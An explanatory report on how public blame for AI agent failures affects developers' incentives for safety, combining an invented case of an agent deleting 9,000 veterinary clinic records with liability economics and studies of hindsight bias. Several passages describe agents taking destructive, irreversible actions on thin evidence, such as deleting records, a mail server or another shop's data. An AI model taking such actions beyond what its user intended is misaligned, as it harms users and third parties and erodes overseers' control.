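# How Public Blame for AI Agent Failures Affects Developers' Incentives for Safety

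## The question, the parties and the steps from blame to safety spending

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal someone gave it by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. When an agent destroys data or acts on the wrong system, people may blame the person who typed the request, that person's employer, the companies that built the product, or the software itself. The companies that build agents decide how much to spend on preventing such failures based partly on what failures cost them, and blame can raise that cost. A public that habitually blames users might therefore unintentionally give these companies less reason to make agents safer.

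An invented case shows how unclear it can be who is at fault. A bookkeeper at a chain of veterinary clinics asks an agent to delete duplicate client records before the end of the month. The clinics' IT manager has given the agent an administrator's password to the live database, because setting up a narrower account would have taken an afternoon. The agent treats any two records with the same phone number as duplicates and deletes 9,000 of them, including the vaccination histories of pets whose owners merely share a household. The last backup is three weeks old. The product had a confirmation prompt, but the bookkeeper switched it off in the first week, after approving about two hundred harmless steps.

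Every party in this story could be blamed. The bookkeeper gave a loose instruction and turned off the prompt. The clinics handed over a master password and neglected their backups. The company that sells the agent gave it the ability to delete permanently and made the prompt appear so often that people stop reading it. Another company trained the underlying model, which matched records on thin evidence and proceeded anyway. The agent itself carried out the deletion. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers much the same list of parties in a case where an agent deleted a mail server, adds the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted access to the command line, and leaves the question of blame unresolved.

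### The parties

The bookkeeper is the user, the person who gives the agent its task or has the job of supervising it. The clinic chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems. A vendor is any company that makes the model or sells the product built on it. When those are two companies, the model developer trains the model and the product maker sells the finished agent.

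The model developer and the product maker are often different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. One party can also hold two roles. A freelancer who installs an agent on a laptop is both user and deployer, and OpenAI is both model developer and product maker for the agent inside ChatGPT.

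The Index has a usable test for what counts as an agent. The system must work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change things in its environment, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. A chatbot that suggests a deletion command to a technician fails this test, and the technician who pastes the command is an obvious person to blame. If the same model has the password and the tools, it can run the command itself, without anyone having to act on its output before the damage occurs.

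Here, an agent failure is an event in which an agent's actions cause loss or harm that its user did not want. OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* uses "failure" more broadly, to include an agent simply doing its task badly. It gives the example of a mistaken purchase, where the company operating the system could have required approval before the agent acted, and the user could have chosen not to let it buy things at all.

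### Cause, blame and liability

Every party in the clinic case caused the loss in the ordinary sense, because the records would probably have survived if any one of them had acted differently. Blame is the further judgment that someone was at fault, while liability is a legal duty to pay.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured cause and blame separately. They told fifty people about a user who asks an AI system to make money and a system that hacks bank accounts to do it. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI 80.4 for causing the loss and 78.4 for blame, and gave the user 42.2 and 45. When a second group read that the user had ordered the hacking, the blame scores were 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. Whether people tend to blame users therefore needs evidence, and the answer may depend heavily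 on who chose the harmful means. The clinic case resembles the first version, though deleting the wrong records is a blunder rather than a crime like hacking bank accounts.

Those two blame scores add up to more than 100 because each party was rated on a separate scale. On separate scales, blaming the user more need not mean blaming the vendor less, although the worry about blaming users assumes that it does. There was still some trade-off when Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, as ratings of the user fell while ratings of the AI hardly moved. An account of a failure that never mentions the vendor may therefore make the user look worse.

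Courts do divide a fixed total of fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 American mock jurors a three-part test of fault: a reasonably careful party would not have acted that way, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and such harm was foreseeable. Causing the harm meets only the second part. The jurors then divided 100% of the fault among the parties, and legal rules converted these percentages into damages. If the loss is $100,000 and the vendor is 20% at fault and a penniless user 80%, the vendor owes $20,000 under proportionate liability, where each defendant pays only for its own fault. Under joint and several liability, where the victim may collect everything from any defendant at fault, the vendor can owe the full $100,000 for the same 20% share.

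Contracts can also shift the cost of failures to another party in advance. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found that the terms of nine AI coding tools consistently leave responsibility with the user.

A vendor's blame share is the fraction of a harm's cost that it ends up bearing through courts, customers, regulators or reputation. The percentage of blame a juror assigns to the vendor affects that share but isn't the same thing. For example, a vendor that nobody sues can still lose the clinics' business.

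### From a failure to a budget

The claim under test has four steps:

1. An agent failure happens, and some account of it gets out.
2. The public settles on who was at fault.
3. That judgment changes the pressure on the vendor from courts, customers, regulators and its own staff.
4. The vendor spends more on safety, or less, than it otherwise would have.

If the public blames the bookkeeper, the argument goes, the clinics' lawyers will see a weak case, other customers will see no reason to switch, and the vendor's engineers will lose the internal argument for delaying the next release. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains the last step by arguing that a company may skip a precaution if it expects legal claims to cost less. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes making companies pay as possibly one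 of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses AI companies of pushing responsibility onto users, and if that is true, the vendor has helped shape the public's judgment.

Any step between blame and safety spending can fail even if the others occur. People might blame the bookkeeper rather than the vendor, and the clinics might still cancel their subscription. Or everyone might blame the vendor, which might then spend money on lawyers rather than safety.

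Spending on safety includes engineers' time, delayed releases and sales lost to a more convenient rival. In the clinic case, the product maker could have asked for confirmation only before deletions, so that the prompt wasn't lost among two hundred routine ones. It could have shipped the agent with read-only access and let the clinics grant more where they needed it. It could have kept deleted records for thirty days so that they could be restored, which helps even after everyone else has made mistakes. It could also have tested the agent on messy copies of real databases before release, and run a monitor that halts any agent deleting thousands of records in a minute. The model developer could have trained the model to ask when a match was doubtful.

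In the OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues give a similar list of seven practices: checking that an agent suits its task, limiting its possible actions, choosing its default behaviour, keeping its reasoning legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to someone, and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

According to public documents, vendors had adopted these measures unevenly by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues reviewed thirty agents. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, and nine ran in a documented sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Outside testers had examined three, and the vendors of twenty-five disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Vendors may do more than they publish, so these counts are a poor measure of safety spending.

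Confirmation prompts can prevent harm, but a bad one prevents almost nothing and still leaves a record that the user approved the agent's action, which makes the user easier to blame. This user is close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

### Reasons to doubt the claim

Blaming users may be right and useful, because users and deployers control things that no vendor can reach. Only the clinics could choose that password and that backup schedule, and a backup from the night before would have limited the damage to a lost morning. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to rely on the whole chain of services, but it also makes the software that coordinates the model and its tools responsible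 for protecting that user from harm. Cloud computing already divides responsibility in a similar way. Amazon taught its customers that it would secure the cloud and that they had to secure what they put there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). Herbosch argues from incentives that a doctor who knows a tool's error rate should answer for relying on it, and that a rule putting every such harm on the developer could keep imperfect but valuable tools off the market.

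The user's share of responsibility depends on what the user could see and change. Herbosch would scale users' accountability to their capacity to make an informed decision, and regards developers as generally the best placed to reduce a product's risks. In practice, users of two of the five browser agents in the Index could not easily step in once a task had started. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want deployers to be responsible, while practitioners say that deployers struggle to monitor every agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) states that people can answer for what they control, but that an agent acting on its own can break the link between control and responsibility. On this view, the bookkeeper bears some responsibility for the prompt but none for the password.

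Another doubt is that vendors may fix faults no matter who is blamed, because an agent that wipes databases is a bad product. Customers who think the bookkeeper foolish may still want an agent that doesn't, and engineers take pride in their work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a command-line tool whose network access was limited at launch. This is weak evidence either way, since a company can also act on blame it expects. Differences between vendors are better evidence. Staufer and colleagues found public information on all eight of their safety topics for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one for the agent Manus. Public habits of blame are unlikely to explain the whole gap, even allowing for the different customers and laws the two companies face.

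The public may also blame "the AI" rather than anyone with a budget. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that people are tempted after a failure to talk as if the model were the organisational actor, even though liability can reach the model's actions only through the organisation. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people assign blame in such cases. In one scenario, similar to that of the clinics, an agent told to speed up a restaurant's website deletes a neighbouring shop's data from a shared server. Across all the scenarios, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI itself. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for the deleted data and put no separate blame on the company behind it, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

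The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim rather than all of it going to the company that built the system (the "deployer" in Nguyen and colleagues' terms, and a vendor in this report's). Much of this shift occurred because everyone's share grew in proportion. After allowing for this, the user or the victim still took more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 responses. Blaming the AI can thus indirectly shift blame to the user, though on this stricter count it usually did not.

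According to *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a California statute in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not stop customers and reporters from believing that it did.

### Which evidence bears on which step

| Kind of evidence | Step it bears on | Main weakness |
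|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | From pressure to spending | Assumes that vendors weigh costs as the models do |
| Laboratory experiments on blame and hindsight | From failure to judgment | Participants read short, tidy stories |
| Experiments on fault shared by people and machines | From failure to judgment | Answers depend on which parties the story names |
| Accident investigations | From failure to judgment | Investigators know far more than the public does |
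| News reports and incident databases | From failure to judgment, in real cases | Reporters' choices may differ from readers' opinions |
| Postmortems of agent failures | From failure to judgment, and the fixes that follow | The company writing one often has a stake in the answer |
| Contracts, court rulings and regulations | From judgment to pressure | A duty to pay on paper may never lead to a payment |
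| Histories of companies in older industries | From pressure to spending | Products and laws differ from those for agents |

Few studies follow a failure through all four steps. Carro and Lagnado stop at the judgment. Nguyen and colleagues also cover the damages a verdict would produce, but their experiment did not let vendors respond by changing their products. Staufer and colleagues catalogue safety measures but do not record who was blamed for what. The link from pressure to spending is probably the hardest to observe for agents, because observing it requires knowing why a company paid for a safeguard, and most vendors publish little even about which safeguards they have.

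## Economic theory: how the share of blame changes what a vendor spends and learns

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out economists' standard way of analyzing how pressure on a company affects its safety spending. It adds what the company spends on preventing accidents to the harm still expected after that spending. The best level of spending makes this total as small as possible. Up to that level, each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and beyond it, each extra dollar prevents less.

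### A vendor that bears part of the harm

Suppose a vendor spends x million dollars on making an agent safer, and expected harm from failures is 100/(1+x) million dollars. With no spending, expected harm is 100 million. The first million spent halves it, and each later million prevents less. The ninth prevents 1.11 million of harm, so it is worth spending, but the tenth prevents only 0.91 million. Society's total cost, x + 100/(1+x), is therefore lowest at x = 9, where expected harm is 10 million and the total is 19 million.

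A vendor that bears only a share s of the harm instead chooses its spending x to minimise x + 100s/(1+x). Setting the derivative to zero gives (1+x)² = 100s, so it spends x = 10√s − 1, or nothing if that is negative. With a 25% share of the blame, the vendor spends 4 and harm is 20, while with a 4% share it spends 1 and harm is 50. It spends nothing if its share is 1% or less.

Reducing a vendor's share of the blame does little damage at first. A vendor whose share falls from 100% to 81% cuts its spending from 9 to 8, and society's total cost rises by only about 0.1, but a fall from 25% to 4% raises the total from 24 to 51. The harm from habitually blaming users therefore depends heavily on how much vendors already pay for failures.

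The vendor's share is probably below 100% even before public opinion has any effect. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) explains that liability gives companies less reason to take care when victims might not sue or the company could not pay in full. Shavell's 2005 survey gives an example in which an accident costing 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the risk to 1%. Suing costs the victim 200, so the victim never sues and the injurer never spends the 1. If the injurer had expected a lawsuit, society's expected cost would have been 4 instead of 100. A few days of lost work seldom justify hiring a lawyer, so many agent failures could fit this pattern.

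### When users can take care too

Users can also prevent failures, for instance by keeping backups or giving an agent a password with narrower access. Suppose users spend $y million on such care and expected harm is 100/((1+x)(1+y)), so that each side's care reduces whatever harm the other side leaves. The best outcome is now x = y = 3.64, with harm of 4.64 and a total cost of about 11.9. The table shows what happens if each side considers only its own costs, in millions of dollars.

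| Who bears the harm | Vendor spends | Users spend | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 3.64 | 3.64 | 4.64 | 11.9 |
| Vendor 100% | 9 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Users 100% | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Half each | 2.68 | 2.68 | 7.37 | 12.7 |
| Vendor 20%, users 80% | 0.71 | 5.84 | 8.55 | 15.1 |

These numbers give some support to blaming users. If vendors paid for everything, users would have no reason to guard their passwords or keep backups, and an equal split costs far less than either extreme. But a vendor that bears only 20% of the blame spends almost nothing, and below about 9.5% it stops spending altogether. A vendor acting alone would keep spending until its share fell to 1%. It stops sooner here because worried users have already removed much of the harm that its spending could prevent.

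The vendor and users look alike in this table only because their care costs the same. Suppose instead that users must spend four times as much to get the same effect, because every customer has to learn and repeat what the vendor could build once. The total cost, including expected harm, is then lowest at 17.1, when the vendor spends about 6.4 and users about 3.4. It rises to 19 if the vendor bears all the harm and to 36 if users do. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent an accident more cheaply the least-cost avoider, an idea that Shavell traces to early work by Guido Calabresi. Strictly, the idea assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. For a failure like the veterinary clinics' lost records, where a nightly backup and a better-designed prompt would each have helped, it is usually best to have both precautions.

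No fixed split in the table reaches 11.9, and none could. At the best outcome, the last million that either side spends prevents exactly one million of harm. A vendor that bears half the harm saves only half a million by spending that last million, so it stops earlier. Each side would spend the right amount only if it bore all of the harm, which is impossible for both when a fixed split divides the harm between them.

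Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved this for any team that divides up a joint result. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills in gaps in the proof, explains why cleverer sharing rules also fail. If people can see only the total result, they can't tell who slacked, so any shortfall must bring every member a penalty large enough to deter that member from slacking. For a team of three, these penalties must add up to about three times the shortfall, but under a rule that only divides the shortfall, they add up to the shortfall itself.

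Total cost is therefore further above the best possible when more parties share the blame. It is 7% above when two parties bear half each, and 18% above when the model developer, the product maker and the users bear a third each and can all reduce harm in the same way.

One solution is to make the parties' combined losses exceed the harm. Rasmusen (1987) introduces the theorem with Mark Twain's joke that France has few railway accidents because somebody has to hang for each one. Shavell notes that everyone would take the right amount of care if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses.

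Reputation can have a similar effect, because clinics that lost their records in the failure may stop doing business with the vendor. In that case, blaming the bookkeeper weakens the vendor's incentive for safety only if it also reduces the vendor's losses.

### Blame that depends on what the vendor did

Another solution is a negligence rule, under which the vendor pays for the harm unless it met a standard of care. Suppose a court sets the standard at x = 3.64. A vendor that meets it spends 3.64 and owes nothing more. If it falls short, it must also pay for all the harm, which brings its costs to at least 8.28 if users take proper care. The vendor therefore meets the standard. Users know they will bear any remaining harm, so they also spend 3.64, and the total cost, including that harm, is 11.9.

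According to Shavell, *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) established this result. A mirror-image rule, under which the vendor pays unless the user was careless, also works. Under both rules, the shares in any one accident still add up to 100%. The rules avoid Holmstrom's problem because the shares depend on what each party did, which a court can investigate, as well as on how much harm there was.

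The vendor's incentive therefore depends on whether the public blames users out of habit or after looking at the facts. If the public blames the user only when the vendor took reasonable care, the vendor has a strong reason to take it. The last row of the table shows what happens when the public instead puts 80% of the blame for every failure on the user, whatever the product was like.

If the negligence rule works perfectly, the vendor spends exactly the right amount on care, so courts never find it liable and users bear every loss. Evidence that users usually bear the losses from agent failures is therefore compatible with both strong and weak incentives for vendors. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what care the vendor took and whether more would have been worthwhile.

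Finding that out is hard. Shavell observes that a court applying negligence has to work out the best level of care, the actual level, and the harm. Under strict liability, where the vendor always pays for harm its product causes, a court needs to know only the harm. Mistakes about the standard are costly. If courts or customers came to regard x = 1 as reasonable because rival products were no better, the vendor would spend 1, users would spend about 6.1, and the total would rise to 14.1.

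A standard also gives companies no incentive to take precautions that it leaves out. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of research into safety technology. A court can check whether a product had a known safeguard more easily than whether its maker did enough research to invent a better one. If the standard leaves out that research, a company will tend to underinvest in it. This could be a serious gap for agents, since nobody yet knows how to build some of the safeguards that users need.

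Standards also usually ignore how much people use a product. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who drive carefully owe nothing to the pedestrians they still hit, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. If careful vendors owe nothing to outsiders whom agents harm, agents will be too cheap in the same way.

Users also choose how often to take a risk. A power mower's owner decides how often to mow, and will mow too often if the manufacturer pays for every injury to a careful owner. An agent's user likewise decides how often to give it a risky job. This is a reason for leaving some of the loss with users, however well the vendor behaves.

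### Buyers who blame themselves

Customers can penalize a vendor for failures without going to court if they refuse to buy unsafe products. In Shavell's models, buyers compare products by their full price, which is the purchase price plus the harm buyers expect to suffer. If buyers know how risky each seller's product is, sellers compete to lower the full price and take the right amount of care, even when they are not legally liable.

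This result holds only if customers can compare the safety of different products. If diners know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which restaurants are clean, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Shavell shows that in that case, without liability, no restaurant would take adequate care. Publicity about agent failures in general is similarly of little use to a careful vendor, because it doesn't show customers which agents are safer.

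Self-blame by buyers can weaken vendors' market incentive to invest in safety, even when buyers know exactly how much each vendor spends on it. Suppose buyers bear all the harm and attribute three-quarters of it to their own mistakes, which they think no product could have prevented. They will then value safety spending at a quarter of its true benefit. Vendors competing for their business will choose the safety spending x that minimises x + 25/(1+x). They will spend 4 instead of 9, just as they would if they were legally liable for 25% of the harm.

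This example depends on the belief that a better product would not have helped. People can blame themselves without believing that. A bookkeeper who thinks "I'm careless with these things" might pay extra for an agent with an undo button. Surveys that cover only who was at fault don't capture this difference, so they are a poor guide to what customers would pay for.

Michael Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) is a founding work on mistaken beliefs of this kind. In *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980) summarise its result as a market failure that can be difficult to remedy. They also take up a weakness that Spence had acknowledged, which is that buyers in his model form their beliefs from the product's actual reliability and sellers have no other way to influence those beliefs.

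Scheffman and Appelbaum let sellers shape those beliefs through warranties and advertising. In their model, competing sellers can profit by misleading buyers about reliability, but never by informing them. If buyers think too highly of a product, a seller who corrects them must pay for the correction and then cut the price or offer a better warranty. A seller who misleads them further can charge more. By the same reasoning, a vendor may gain by persuading customers that agent failures are mostly the customers' own fault. The model leaves out reputation and legal penalties for deception, which Scheffman and Appelbaum say would both discourage sellers from misleading buyers.

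A warranty gives a vendor a reason to prevent failures, because the vendor has to pay for them, but only if buyers want the warranty. Shavell notes that people who underestimate a risk find a full warranty overpriced, and those who see no risk find it worthless. Customers who blame themselves for failures may turn down a warranty that would have made the vendor careful.

Under strict liability, the vendor pays for the harm and includes the expected cost in its price, so buyers face the right price even if they misjudge the risk or know nothing about it. This holds at least for losses that money can compensate. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* finds that in industries with few competitors, strict liability still leads companies to make the product safe enough, but a company with market power already sells too little, and the higher price reduces sales further.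 If its market power is great enough, negligence becomes the better rule. This could matter for agents because a few companies supply the models behind most of them, although the finding concerns how many agents people buy and not how safe they are.

Economists and lawyers disagree about how far the market can replace liability. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) describes Polinsky and Shavell's argument that companies should be liable only for harm to outsiders, because customers already pay less for products that may harm them. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that customers and outsiders can be hard to separate, as with a smoker whose family breathes the smoke. The clinics are the vendor's customers, but the pet owners whose records vanished are not, and they had no say in which agent the clinics bought.

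Even well-informed customers may get a product with the wrong level of safety. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (2020) explains that the market sets a product's safety to suit the marginal buyer, who is undecided about buying it. If an agent's undecided buyers are programmers with good backups, the vendor may favor speed over safety, and the clinics will get the same agent.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

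The curve 100/(1+x) keeps the arithmetic simple, but nobody has measured the real one. If each extra million instead removed a constant proportion of the remaining harm, so that harm was 100e^(−x), a vendor bearing all the harm would spend 4.6 and leave harm of 1. With a 25% share it would spend 3.2, only 30% less, but harm would quadruple. On the original curve, the same cut in share more than halves spending and doubles harm. A smaller share reduces spending and increases harm on both curves, but the size of the spending cut alone can be a poor guide to how much harm increases.

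Real safeguards also tend to be all-or-nothing. For example, a product either keeps deleted records for thirty days or it doesn't. Models in Brown's tradition, by contrast, usually let care and risk vary smoothly, as Feldman and Frost note in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*. If the feature costs 2 million and prevents 10 million in harm, the vendor will build it whenever its share of the blame is above 20%. A fall in that share from 90% to 30% would not change the decision, but a fall from 21% to 19% would. Studies that find no response to a modest shift in blame may have looked only at shares on one side of such a threshold.

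The worked model also treats the vendor's share as fixed, although vendors can spend money to change it. At a 25% share, the vendor's own costs are 9 million: 4 million for safety and 5 million for its part of the harm. At a 4% share, they are 3 million. The vendor would therefore pay up to 6 million for lawyers, contract terms or publicity that cut its share from 25% to 4%. The rest of society would lose far more from that change than the vendor gained.

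These models assume that vendors care only about costs and know what those costs are. Real companies employ some people who dislike shipping dangerous products and others who dislike delays. Their managers may overreact to an embarrassing headline or ignore a lawsuit that is years away. Researchers also can't use algebra alone to determine what share a real vendor bears or whether public blame changes it, because the answers depend on juries, customers and budgets.

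### What the vendor finds out

The analysis so far assumes that the vendor knows how dangerous its product is. Often the vendor would have to pay to find out, by testing the agent or investigating a failure, and its share of the blame affects whether that is worth doing.

Suppose harm is either 196/(1+x) or 4/(1+x) with equal probability, so the average is still 100/(1+x). A vendor that bears all the harm and doesn't know which is true spends 9 million, for an expected total cost of 19 million. If it finds out first, it spends 13 million on the dangerous product or 1 million on the safe one, and its expected total cost falls to 15 million. It would therefore pay up to 4 million for a test that showed which was true. A vendor with a 25% share would pay at most 2 million, and one with a 4% share about 0.6 million. A test costing 3 million would be worth running for society, but only the vendor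 that bears all the harm would run it.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examined this incentive formally. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports the main result, that strict liability leads companies to learn as much as they should, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

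They then add insurance, which most businesses have, and find that a cautious company may prefer not to know how risky it is. An uninformed company can buy cover at a premium that reflects the average risk, but if it investigates, it may learn that it belongs in the expensive group. Information is free in their model, so a company with this preference would turn down even a free test. They add in a footnote that insurers often raise premiums after claims, which restores some of the incentive.

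Information reduces harm only if people have it before they decide how much care to take. An investigation after a failure comes too late for the clinics' records, but it can still change the next version of the agent. What it changes depends on who investigates. If everyone blames the bookkeeper, the clinics will probably do it, and they can find out why the bookkeeper switched off the prompt. But they can't easily learn why the agent treated a shared phone number as proof of a duplicate, or how many other customers have switched off the same prompt. Only the vendor has that information, and it has less reason to look into the failure when the bookkeeper gets the blame.

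Blaming users could become self-reinforcing. Courts need evidence about the vendor's care to apply a negligence rule, and buyers need it to compare products. If early blame falls on users and nobody examines the product, courts and buyers will lack the facts that could have shifted blame to the vendor. None of the models here includes this feedback loop, so it remains a plausible guess.

Maeda and Buening (2026) argue in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* that when people discuss the harms of interacting with human-seeming AI as "safety" issues, they treat those harms as malfunctions or user errors, and so look to technical fixes and disclosures. People who see the same harms as structural problems would look to outside regulators. If this is right, the first description of a failure influences which remedies people consider.

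People may also blame the AI system itself. Social scientists have often called this scapegoating, meaning that blame lands on a less powerful or less culpable target and protects the people who made the decisions. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, a *PNAS* opinion article, trace this view to an era of rule-based software, when investigators could follow a fault back to a particular bug and its designer. They agree that an AI system cannot be responsible for anything and that companies can hide behind it, but they think the scapegoating view throws away useful evidence. They object that it treats blame as irrational even though people are reacting to systems that really are opaque and unpredictable, leaves out blame's role as a sign of violated trust or expectations, and gives institutions little guidance on what to do with the public's reaction.

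Their alternative is to treat blame as a diagnostic signal and sort it by the kind of complaint.

| Blame narrative | Typical complaint | What it may reveal | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | People could not understand the system | Transparency and explanations |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The design took decisions away from people | Human oversight and ways to intervene |
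| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | The outcome broke a moral or safety norm | Technical fixes, and the norms governing the system's use |

The proposal is a sensible way to begin an investigation. If a hundred customers complain that they couldn't stop an agent, they have probably found a design problem, whatever they think about machines and morality. Complaints are less reliable for establishing the cause, because people who approved a bad action have a motive to say they had no control, and people who don't understand a system may be wrong about why it failed. Killoran and Park base their categories on earlier studies but don't test whether each kind of complaint leads investigators to the right fault, and they leave the link between blame narratives and legal outcomes to future research.

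The categories also cover only blame directed at AI. When the public blames the bookkeeper, there is no complaint about the agent to classify. The bookkeeper might have said that nobody could read two hundred prompts, which would have pointed to a problem with the design. People who think a failure was their own fault are less likely to report it to the vendor as a design problem, or to report it at all.

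Killoran and Park open with a case in which patients' silence may have mattered a great deal. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that they say wrongly denied care. They allege that the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong and kept using the algorithm because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. nH Predict was a predictive algorithm, not an agent, and UnitedHealth was in the position of a deployer. Still, appeals cost an insurer money and alert it to possible errors, so if the families are right, UnitedHealth was under very little of either kind of pressure to fix the tool.

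## Laboratory experiments on blame and hindsight

A negligence rule gives a vendor good incentives only if people can judge correctly what the vendor should have done before the failure. They nearly always make this judgment afterwards, when they already know the outcome, such as lost records. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how knowing the outcome affects judgment, mostly with stories about wars, surgery and car accidents.

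### Hindsight bias

The classic demonstration of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read no ending, and others read one of four: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. In a group of 100 English-speaking students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four stories, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

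Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the probability they gave the ending still rose by an average of 9.2 points. Another 94 students tried to guess the answers of people who hadn't known the ending, and their guesses rose by 8.7 points. Anyone who blames an engineer for failing to foresee a deletion makes a similar guess about what another person could have known.

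The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage reported that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students in a Hebrew-speaking group rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7 if they had read that the British won and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, an odd line in an agent's log may look like a clear warning only to people who know about the deletion.

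Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the finding with 890 people, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but studies from 2024 and 2025 failed to replicate it. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of 0.39. The bias is probably real but too modest for every study to detect.

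### Outcome bias

People may also think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey showed this outcome bias in 1988 with only twenty American undergraduates, who rated fifteen medical decisions. Each student saw the same decision succeed and fail, and some gave both versions the same rating because they remembered their earlier answer.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided that problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one version. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate at 1.78 if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. Even the 44 people who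 said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher if the operation succeeded (1.71) than if it failed (0.96).

After a failure, participants also rated the decision lower if the physician had made it (0.45) than if the patient had (0.90). After a success, the two ratings were almost the same. People may therefore judge an expert who takes a risk with someone else's health more harshly than a person who takes a risk with their own. If the same holds for software, people would judge vendors more harshly than users who took the same risk themselves, but this evidence comes from a single medical story.

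Aiyer and colleagues also found that participants gave the decision-maker more "responsibility" for a success (6.01 out of 7) than for a failure (5.51). Someone can evidently be responsible for an outcome without being at fault, so a survey that asks who was responsible for a deletion by an AI agent may not measure blame.

Moral judgments can change much more with the outcome. In a story from Martin and Cushman (2016), a woman drives through a pile of leaves. When two children hiding in the pile died, 94% of participants wanted to punish her, but when it hid only large sticks, 85% wanted no punishment.

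### A missing precaution, before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Under American judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the potential loss multiplied by its probability.

Seventy-six Stanford students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony, with slides, about a city's new drawbridge. In winter, ice and debris could catch under the bridge, dam the river and cause a flood costing $1 million. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river and raise the bridge in time. Hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

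| What the students did | Number of students | Favoured the precaution or held the city liable |
|---|---|---|
| Decided in advance, as members of a planning committee | 25 | 24% |
| Judged the city as jurors after a flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Judged the city as jurors after a flood, with instructions against hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

The instructions in the last row told jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, but had almost no effect. Earlier researchers had urged people to think harder, paid them for unbiased answers and warned them about the bias, all without success. Making people state reasons why something else could have happened had reduced the bias but not removed it. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors only had to imagine alternatives, and they may not have done so. Hiding the accident from whoever judges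 the precaution might remove the bias, but a jury would probably guess that something had gone wrong.

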